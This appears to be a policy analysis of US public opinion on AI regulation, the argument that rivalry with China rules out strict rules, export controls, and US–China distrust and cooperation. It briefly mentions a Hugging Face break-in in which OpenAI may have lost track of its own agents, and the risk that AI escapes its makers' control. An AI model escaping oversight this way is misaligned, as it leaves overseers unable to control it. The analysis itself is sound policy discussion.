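Many polls in this debate come from organizations that want a particular result. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path" for AI (TIME, *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*). TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025, and 69% said they would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race (*National Tracking Poll*, 2025). A poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens, found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

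A sponsor can influence a poll's results through its choice of question, without tampering with the numbers. TechNet asked whether people would be concerned, and respondents could say yes without giving anything up. The AI Policy Institute described its standards as preventing bioweapons and loss of control, while its no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. Only 8% picked the no-regulation option, which is unsurprising given that wording. Such polls are poor evidence of how many people hold a view unless an independent poll gets similar results.

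In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI or moving as fast as possible so that the United States would be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of respondents in each party chose the careful approach. Fox found a similar result eighteen months later in a random sample from a national voter file.

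Comparisons within a sponsored survey are also more reliable than its headline result. Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% among the same people on the same day, so a skewed sample is unlikely to explain the drop. Results that go against the sponsor's interest deserve extra weight. America's New Majority Project was looking for ways to weaken support for restrictions, yet respondents still favored limits by 50% to 33% after its prompt about China.

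### Working with other countries, and trusting China to comply

In Fox's May 2026 poll, voters agreed by 80% to 19% that AI regulation should protect the public before it promotes innovation, with only six points between the parties. The same voters then divided by party over whether to work with other countries. Six in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate with them, 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently, and independents split evenly.

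People seem to care whether "other countries" means Canada or China. When Gallup asked how America should develop its AI technology, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a small group of the closest allies, and 14% alone. Even among Republicans, only 19% preferred working alone. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters supported coordinating with allies on standards by 55% to 26%.

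A detailed proposal can win even more support. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs people on a policy and gives them the best arguments on each side before asking for their decision. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 3,610 registered voters considered a treaty under which an international agency would inspect large AI projects. Seventy-seven per cent wanted the United States to work towards it, including 71% of Republicans. The proposal did not name China, but under its terms members would put pressure on countries that did not join.

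The programme later tested the worry about rivals more directly by asking about a treaty to ban weapons that fire without a human decision. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports its 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, which included the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74% still supported it, down from 81% the year before. Republicans and Democrats responded almost identically. These surveys are a good guide to what people might think after a fair briefing, but few voters get one.

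America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Only 4% had a great deal of trust. The question did not mention inspections, so it measures only whether people trust China to keep a promise.

People can distrust China in this way and still support an agreement. In November 2023, an AI Policy Institute poll found 59% in favour of an American-Chinese agreement to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% against, according to China Brief's *Survey* (2024). If the 59% and the earlier figure for distrust were both right for the same public, at least a third of Americans would distrust China to keep an AI agreement and still want to sign one.

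Worry about China may affect whom people trust to run AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, used the same survey as RAND's report on leadership to ask who should "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The most common answer was "none of the above", followed by multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business. People more worried about a Chinese lead were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but not significantly less likely to choose a multinational body. Sargent and colleagues treat the answers as views on oversight, but operating an AI system differs from inspecting one. A person might welcome a joint laboratory and still object to foreign inspectors in American data centres.

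### The seven-country experiment and opinion in China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave American and Chinese respondents the same choices. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, so that researchers could estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a proposal.

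Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred government rules to company rules, and international rules to national ones, but these effects were about a quarter as large. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of these preferences. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favoured safety most strongly.

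The overall preference for international rules came from the five countries that do not lead in AI. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The American result fits the 51 to 49 split in Fox's poll. Democrats and Republicans leaned in opposite directions in that poll, and if they did so here too, their preferences would cancel out. Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell people which countries would take part in the international rules or how anyone would enforce them, so their experiment tested the appeal of the word "international" more than that of a treaty that binds a rival.

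Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, and they wanted the government to do it. They leaned towards safety over innovation, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Other surveys find them optimistic about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford figures showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. A survey by University College London researchers found that fewer than 10% worry that AI will destroy jobs, according to South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026).

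The distrust is mutual. In a survey of 2,506 Chinese people between October 2025 and January 2026, 73% saw the United States as a threat to national security, mainly because of Taiwan and trade. Yet *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that respondents put technological innovation among both the areas of greatest threat and the areas of greatest mutual interest. Similarly, *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found that respondents believed the United States was trying to contain China, but they still supported economic cooperation with the United States.

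There is less evidence on what Chinese people think about restraint. In April 2024, researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities for China Brief. Of these students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023, between 58% and 61% supported a pause. But 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85% wanted their government to regulate AI.

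Students at two elite universities are not typical of China, and they may have been careful about what they said. Their answers were anonymous, but they had to give an account name on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, to be paid. Their support for regulation and cooperation matched the Chinese government's position, so it is hard to tell whether they were being sincere or cautious. They had less reason to hide their views on a pause.

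## The argument that rivalry with China rules out strict regulation

Opponents of strict AI rules in Washington usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Strict rules would slow American frontier development materially.
2. China would not slow down in step.
3. China would then catch up with the United States or overtake it.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI faster.

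If all four hold, the United States should not adopt strict rules on its own, even if AI is very dangerous. More evidence of danger therefore does little to rebut the argument. Some people who want strict rules accept much of it. In February 2025, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that the warning about China jumping ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct".

President Trump gives the shortest version of the argument: "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supplied the second and fourth premises when he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). In June 2026, he had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further,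 saying that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that a policy delaying American releases by even a month "could add significant risk to American leadership". He also thinks falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger security problem than any particular danger from AI.

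### How much time the rules would cost

Strict rules vary widely in how much delay they cause, and some cause almost none. The table compares the delays from the main proposals with delays companies have already accepted.

| Measure | Delay | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published risk plans | Staff time only | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Little, unless they find a problem | Nothing |
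| Voluntary government access before release | Up to 30 days | Release |
| Anthropic's trial wait before a new model helps improve later ones | 14 days | Research that uses the new model |
| Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining | At least six weeks | Training |
| The wait Amodei wants in law | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer if the agency extends it | Research that uses the new model |
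| The Sanders-Casar pause | No fixed length | Training, fine-tuning and new releases above the threshold |

Zuckerberg does not estimate what compliance would cost or how long any particular bill would delay a company. The month he mentions refers to releases, and his reason is partly commercial: customers want the most advanced model, so even a two-month advantage is very valuable. A late release costs a company sales but does not take time away from research, so a release test could cost Meta a month of revenue without setting American capability back by a month. The delay might even slow Chinese labs a little, since they cannot copy a model's answers until they have access to it.

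He also proposes an inspection that would take hardly any time. Companies would give the government checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model saved during training. They would also provide technical staff to help officials find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. Officials would see the model earlier than under a pre-release test, but they could not hold it back, which is the main difference from what Amodei wants.

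In June 2026 the administration imposed a delay of its own when it banned Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks. It feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, it had to use export control law because no law on AI safety existed. The ban restricted who could use the models but not Anthropic's research, so it is weak evidence about longer delays. But it shows that officials who reject a slowdown will accept some lost time when a danger seems concrete enough.

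David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects instead to compulsion, and to rules that he thinks would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. He told AI companies that he would support them if they slowed down voluntarily, and that they should "stop pretending" they needed permission. If all the leading companies slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much time as it would under a law.

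A long pause clearly satisfies the first premise, but a waiting period is harder to judge. If a company did no other research during a wait of 60 to 90 days, three such waits would take six to nine months, which is the whole American lead. The real loss would be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but it would grow as new models did more of the research.

Some rules can put a country at a disadvantage without slowing its developers. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. China is ahead in open weights, and its Qwen models were downloaded three billion times in six months. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would take no time to follow, but no developer of open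 weights could comply. Lawmakers could limit this disadvantage by applying the rule only to the most dangerous models.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Bessent's claim that China won't pause suggests that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it is. They see less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they say that in public China neither talks nor behaves as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves.

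Ó hÉigeartaigh studied the story's origins with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. One co-author describes their findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Much of the evidence comes from Chinese government plans. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people). It aims mainly to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic change. About AGI, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

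A state-led push for AGI would require the Chinese government to pool the country's chips, and it has not done so. By the time of the article, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think that an AI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

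There is good evidence on the other side. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and was therefore committed to AI leadership. Gao does not speak for the government, and wanting to stop others from dominating is different from wanting superintelligence. Still, an American official could reasonably expect either aim to lead to the same spending on chips.

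It is also unclear why spending is low. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a large bet on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If the shortage explains their caution, they might start racing once they had the chips. A secret programme would not appear in public documents, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does in public.

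On balance, the evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government is not racing to build superintelligence. But the second premise can hold without such a race. If American labs stood still, a Chinese company that wanted only to sell better software to factories would keep improving its models and close the gap. Bessent is probably right that China would not join a pause that the United States announced alone.

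However, China would probably slow down somewhat. If the frontier moved more slowly, its labs would have less American work to copy, although they would still have the existing gap to close. Whether China would slow down under an agreement depends partly on its record as a negotiating partner.

### How technology companies promoted the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors trace the China argument back almost a decade. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

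By 2024 opponents of safety laws were regularly using the argument. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements with a similar message in 2025. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry to support faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI.

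The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes the same pattern in competition policy and data privacy. Defence contractors benefited too. Scale AI, whose chief executive told Congress that China was outspending America on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

Companies have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies, so a government cannot choose between those policies on the basis of the race alone. Anthropic cites it in favour of tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia, which sells them, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

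None of this proves the argument wrong, since a company can profit from a true warning. Transformer accepts that some people who make the argument have sincere and legitimate concerns. The study does explain why legislators hear the argument so often, and it gives them a reason to check factual claims like Altman's before acting on them.

Talk of a race could also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to compete if it believes America is racing. At a meeting during Shanghai's AI conference in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed to the first line of Trump's new Action Plan, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. The participant said this line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

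### How much room a lead leaves

Amodei told ChinaTalk that if America had a two-year lead over China, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. With today's lead of six to nine months, spending the same six months would leave it zero to three months ahead.

He has stuck to that reasoning. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he thinks the lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves, and that going beyond that limit would be a serious risk to national security. Zuckerberg similarly concedes that American labs may sometimes be more than a few months ahead, and that taking longer to deal with new risks may then be safer.

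Trump is more confident about the lead than either of them. After his summit with Xi Jinping in September, he said that America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, America could accept a delay of several months and still be ahead, but he gave the lead as a reason for refusing to slow down.

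China would also find it easier to catch up than to overtake. Once a lab reaches the frontier, it can no longer copy others and has to make its own discoveries, which takes many experiments and therefore many chips, which China is short of. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the US slowed down for a little longer than its lead, China would probably draw level, but it would need a much longer slowdown to build a large lead of its own.

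American policy can change how much room there is. Anthropic thinks that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed three gaps:

- Smuggling. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- Data centres abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which was legal because export law covered selling chips and not renting them out.
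- Distillation. Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers.

The government has started on the second of these. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government has mostly responded to distillation with accusations. In September the FBI and two other agencies said that Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. If Chinese labs had no American work to draw on, the gap might be 13 or 14 months. That would be enough for Amodei's six months of safety work and would still leave America with about the lead it has now.

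The gaps are hard to close. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that the administration has held back from harsher action on smuggling and distillation, partly because China could cut off the rare earths that American missiles and drones need. Amodei himself expects some smuggling. In 2025 he thought DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, and he argued that controls could not stop purchases of that size but could stop a company from getting a million chips.

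Chinese labs have also learned to do more with fewer chips. Kumari cites figures from the measurement firm Larridin showing that Chinese models handled about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Phenomenal World (2025), an economics publication, considers the chip restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes computing power, so the side with more chips should have an advantage there too. American models still do better on the hardest tasks, which suggests that efficiency has made up for only part of the chip shortage.

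### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than going faster

Anthropic makes the most detailed case for the fourth premise, in two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months. When American labs release a model with important new abilities, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to repair their computer systems and write the rules, and Beijing has more reason to cooperate.

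In the other scenario, the United States has left the gaps open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, its hackers get deeper into American infrastructure, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Anthropic worries most about repression, because authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch and punish others, and powerful AI may remove that need.

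These scenarios support a narrower claim than the premise. Even in the bad one, China is close behind rather than ahead, and the harm comes from how it uses the AI it has. Much of that harm would not depend on who was first, since the Chinese government could automate surveillance at home with models a year behind the best. No one loses control of an AI system in either scenario, so the comparison leaves out the risk that people who want strict rules fear most.

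Rendall and colleagues make that risk central to their argument. They see three dangers in a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, and both countries could lose control of what they build, so that "AI itself wins the race". Safe AI takes longer to develop than unsafe AI, so each side has a reason to cut corners.

The danger of war comes from uncertainty. Governments can't measure AI capability the way they can count missiles, so each side might believe it would win a conflict. If one side appeared close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack its data centres to stop it. Rendall and colleagues admit that this is hard to imagine while both countries have nuclear weapons and superintelligence remains theoretical. They think it would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly.

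Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter assumes that the country with the best model would dominate the others. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country powerful. If AI does become strong enough to outweigh them, he asks, why assume that the United States would still control it? These questions are a problem for the argument, because a small lead probably wouldn't be decisive, and a lead large enough to be decisive would involve systems that their makers may be unable to control. The argument is strongest for a period in which AI is powerful enough to decide a war but still obeys its owners, and nobody knows whether there would be such a period or how long it would last.

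People also mean different things by winning. Sacks has defined it as a world that runs on American technology, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. On their view, winning means gaining market share, which a country can lose and regain. That is a reason to be careful with rules that hurt exports, but the stakes are much lower than those in Bessent's warning.

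Whether a rule is worth having depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much the rule changes its chance. Suppose a rule would make losing control of AI three percentage points less likely and a Chinese lead one point more likely. The rule is worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, but not if a Chinese lead is five times worse. These numbers are invented, but neither Zuckerberg nor Anthropic offers real ones. Without them, someone can agree that a Chinese lead would be terrible and still support a rule that makes it only slightly more likely.

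### Using export controls to buy time for safety

Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous and still wants regulation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes the same combination in his June proposals, which called for binding audits of frontier models while treating AI as a strategic weapon. The two positions are compatible if America has a lead. A rule that delays America by less than that lead does not put China ahead, so the fourth premise does not apply.

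Export controls are meant to provide that time. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding its rival back. Accelerating leaves less time to be careful, while controls widen the gap without speeding up anyone's research. He admitted that the approach might be futile. According to Kumari, by September 2026 he thought stricter controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

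Anthropic also believes that a large American lead over China makes strict regulation politically possible. In a close race, it argues, American companies would feel more pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to pass rules for fear of falling behind.

The argument's weak point is that whoever is ahead might not give up any of their lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues raise this objection against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed in 2024 that America should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it during the most dangerous period. His plan depended on the government caring about safety, and on China neither attacking first nor refusing America's terms. Trump's remarks in September support the doubt about whether the government would put safety first. He believed that America was at least a year ahead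 and concluded that it should keep going.

Companies also have commercial reasons to use up the time that a lead over China gives them, since that lead doesn't protect Anthropic from competition with OpenAI. Amodei's own solution is law, because every American company has to obey it. Export controls can create the time, but it would take domestic rules to make companies use it for safety. Someone who accepts the safety case for the controls therefore has a reason to want regulation too.

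### Whether the controls make the race worse

Paul Triolo, who analyses Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) that export controls intensify the AI race. American officials adopted them, he says, because they believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Once Beijing believes the same, neither government will let the other reach AGI without responding. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and China might act against the island if it thought those chips had brought American companies close to AGI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a similar "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls push China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

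Triolo also thinks that the controls prevent cooperation on safety, because no worldwide set of safeguards can work without China. Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay, which asked for a slowdown and a ban on selling China powerful chips, supports him. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay, and *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the response as a rejection of a "Cold War script". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai told reporters that China would like America to remove its "containment measures" if America wants cooperation on AI.

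But the controls have not prevented all cooperation. With most of them still in force, Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November. That is much less than a joint limit on AI development, but it may be about as far as cooperation can go while one side is trying to hold the other back. Anthropic expects the opposite, that China will be more willing to make a deal when it is far behind, but neither view has been properly tested.

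Finally, Triolo complains that the controls speed up China's own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing launched its big chip programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese manufacturers still cannot make enough good chips. Amodei agrees with Triolo that China will probably catch up in chips eventually, perhaps in 10 to 15 years. But he expects the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030, when the controls should still work. Triolo thinks the controls will take too long to give America a clear advantage, and that AGI may arrive first.

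So far the chip figures support Amodei, while Triolo is more convincing on the politics. The controls probably gain time, but they also make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei wants as his final step. Protecting American models from theft and distillation might gain some of the same time with less diplomatic damage. It could still harm relations, since China calls the accusations of copying groundless and has promised to retaliate if Washington acts against its companies.

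### Which rules the argument rules out

Even if all four premises hold, they count only against rules that delay American development by more than its lead over China and leave China free to continue. The clearest example is the Sanders-Casar pause, if the United States adopted it alone, because it has no fixed length. The premises also count against a national moratorium on data centres if it lasts long enough to erode the American advantage in compute, and against a permanent ban on superintelligence that applies only to American companies, because it would not stop anyone in China from building it.

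Amodei's proposed waiting period is a borderline case. A single wait of 60 to 90 days fits within the current lead, but a wait after every model might not. A legislator who took the argument seriously could let the regulator shorten the wait when the lead shrinks and lengthen it when the lead grows.

The argument does not rule out transparency laws, incident reports, protection for employees who report problems, or embedded evaluators, since these take almost no time. Nor does it rule out government tests on models during training, or a power to stop a particular model when the tests find something seriously wrong. Stopping a model would cause delay, but only when there was evidence that continuing was dangerous. Rules that force companies to guard their models against theft would lengthen the lead over China.

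The argument is also compatible with a much stricter rule, including a long pause, if China is bound by it and complies, because the second premise would then be false.

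## What distrust between Washington and Beijing consists of

An agreement that bound China would remove much of the objection to strict rules, but many Americans doubt China would keep it. In September 2026, David Sacks told Fox News that it would be impossible to check whether China honoured its promises on AI. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

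Sacks worried that China would cheat. Other people who distrust China think it wants to harm the United States, that it comes to talks to get something else, or that it couldn't make its own AI companies obey. These are four separate beliefs, and a measure that deals with one may do nothing about the others.

| Belief about the rival | What could help | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| It has hostile aims (distrust of intentions) | Defences, deterrence, keeping a lead | Inspections alone, since a hostile state can obey an agreement and do harm outside it |
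| It would cheat on an agreement (distrust of compliance) | Verification, and a way to respond to a breach | Assurances of goodwill |
| It negotiates for some other purpose | A narrow agenda, and readiness to walk away | Paying for safety promises with concessions |
| It cannot control its own developers | Stronger regulators, incident reports, emergency contacts | Threats against a government that already wants to comply |

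A person can hold any of these beliefs without the rest. McGuire notes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up an emergency hotline in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American could believe that the Soviet leaders wanted to dominate the world and still expect them to answer the hotline, because an accidental nuclear war would have killed them too.

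Yao Xu and four colleagues point out in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that a company could announce a slowdown and carry on in private. It might cheat only to protect its market share, not out of hostility.

A negotiator who has another purpose may still be honest about the deal. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) considers the possibility that Chinese officials would offer more work on safety in exchange for looser chip controls. They might fully keep that bargain and mean America no harm. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, would still turn it down because he thinks half-hearted safety work done as a favour to another country won't succeed.

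The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the doubt about control. A Chinese official could have believed the American government was honest and well-meaning and still worried that OpenAI had lost track of its own agents. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI while the government has the power to act in a crisis.

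### Repression at home and the copying of American models

The best-documented reason to fear the Chinese government's aims is how it treats people at home. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) reports that it uses facial recognition widely and has used AI to enforce its policies towards the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. The government also punishes speech. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, published by People's Daily Online, describes how police detained a man in Jiangsu province they accused of using AI to invent a story about the punishment of two officials.

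This is strong evidence of how the Chinese government would use better AI at home, and some evidence of how it would treat other people who came under its power. It is much weaker evidence of whether China would break an agreement, because a government that represses its own citizens can still keep a promise to another government when that suits it.

The accusations of copying bear more directly on compliance. The Associated Press reports that American officials describe "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and that China replies that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry". McGuire blames Beijing itself for the copying and for chip smuggling, but the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese companies in September, and a company that is behind has its own commercial reasons to copy. However, Chinese regulators supervise these companies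 closely, so the government probably knows something about copying on this scale and most likely tolerates it.

Breaking an American company's terms of use is much less serious than breaking a treaty, and the two governments had no agreement on AI that forbade the copying. But the copying does suggest that Chinese labs would look for ways around an unenforced limit. McGuire also says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. That would be better evidence about compliance than repression or copying, but he gives no examples.

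### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The evidence that Beijing negotiates for some purpose other than safety comes largely from one meeting, the American and Chinese governments' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at President Biden's National Security Council, writes that the United States sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who "complained" about export controls on AI chips. He concludes that the Chinese government sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up.

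MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, agree about who attended but explain the meeting differently. They call it a mismatch, in which the conversation drifted towards politics and trade because China had sent political and foreign policy officials. If they are right, better preparation would solve much of the problem, and each government should send senior officials with technical experts.

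In the two governments' summaries of their first AI dialogue, American officials raised China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese side protested against "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. TechCentral had reported the day before, in *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024), that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation, so the Chinese diplomats had little reason to expect relief from the controls. Harjani (2024) noted in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* that neither side was aiming for a substantive result.

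McGuire's description of the complaints is credible because it matches China's public summary, but his conclusion goes further than the meeting supports. Chinese diplomats would probably have complained about chip controls whether or not their government cared about AI safety, because the controls were its main grievance about AI. McGuire also does not say that the diplomats offered a trade, only that they complained.

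Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant result of the contacts on AI. China agreed even though the chip controls stayed in place, so it does not insist on access to chips in return for every statement about AI. But MacCarthy and Schonander say each government wanted to keep humans in charge for its own reasons and would have done so whatever the other did. An agreement to limit frontier training would require China to give something up, and the nuclear statement is little evidence of whether it would.

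### How China regulates its own developers

China's domestic rules are good evidence that it can control its AI companies. According to Sheehan, it has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years. Companies have to register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan adds that none of this slowed innovation dramatically.

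A government that can do this could probably also order a few large companies to stop a training run. The United States, where testing before release is voluntary, would find that harder. Open-weight models are the main exception, since even the state cannot recall them after release.

China's AI rules are weaker evidence of what its leaders want. Regulators wrote the first ones to keep AI from disrupting the state's control of online information. They later used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin work on safeguards for agents. Information control remains a goal. 經濟通's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that draft rules from late November would bar AI companies from generating content that endangers national security or departs from mainstream values.

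Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Beijing worries more about AI helping to start a mass movement against the Communist Party than about human extinction. He also says that Chinese companies, which have few chips, see self-improving AI as a long way off, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* Other governments should therefore ask what China tests for, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss forbidden political subjects may still help someone design a virus.

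On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the agency was speeding up broader legislation to cover AI models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that the government would set safety standards for a model's whole life and require developers to disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. Companies would get transition periods and room to experiment. Wang called on countries to trust each other more and to share information about vulnerabilities.

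Chinese officials had made similar promises before. The justice minister made one in March (Xinhua, *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026), the vice-minister made one in May (Global Times, *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*, 2026), and the planning agency made one in July (Tang, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*, 2026). The November promise is more specific, but the text of the law will be better evidence, especially if it lets regulators stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model.

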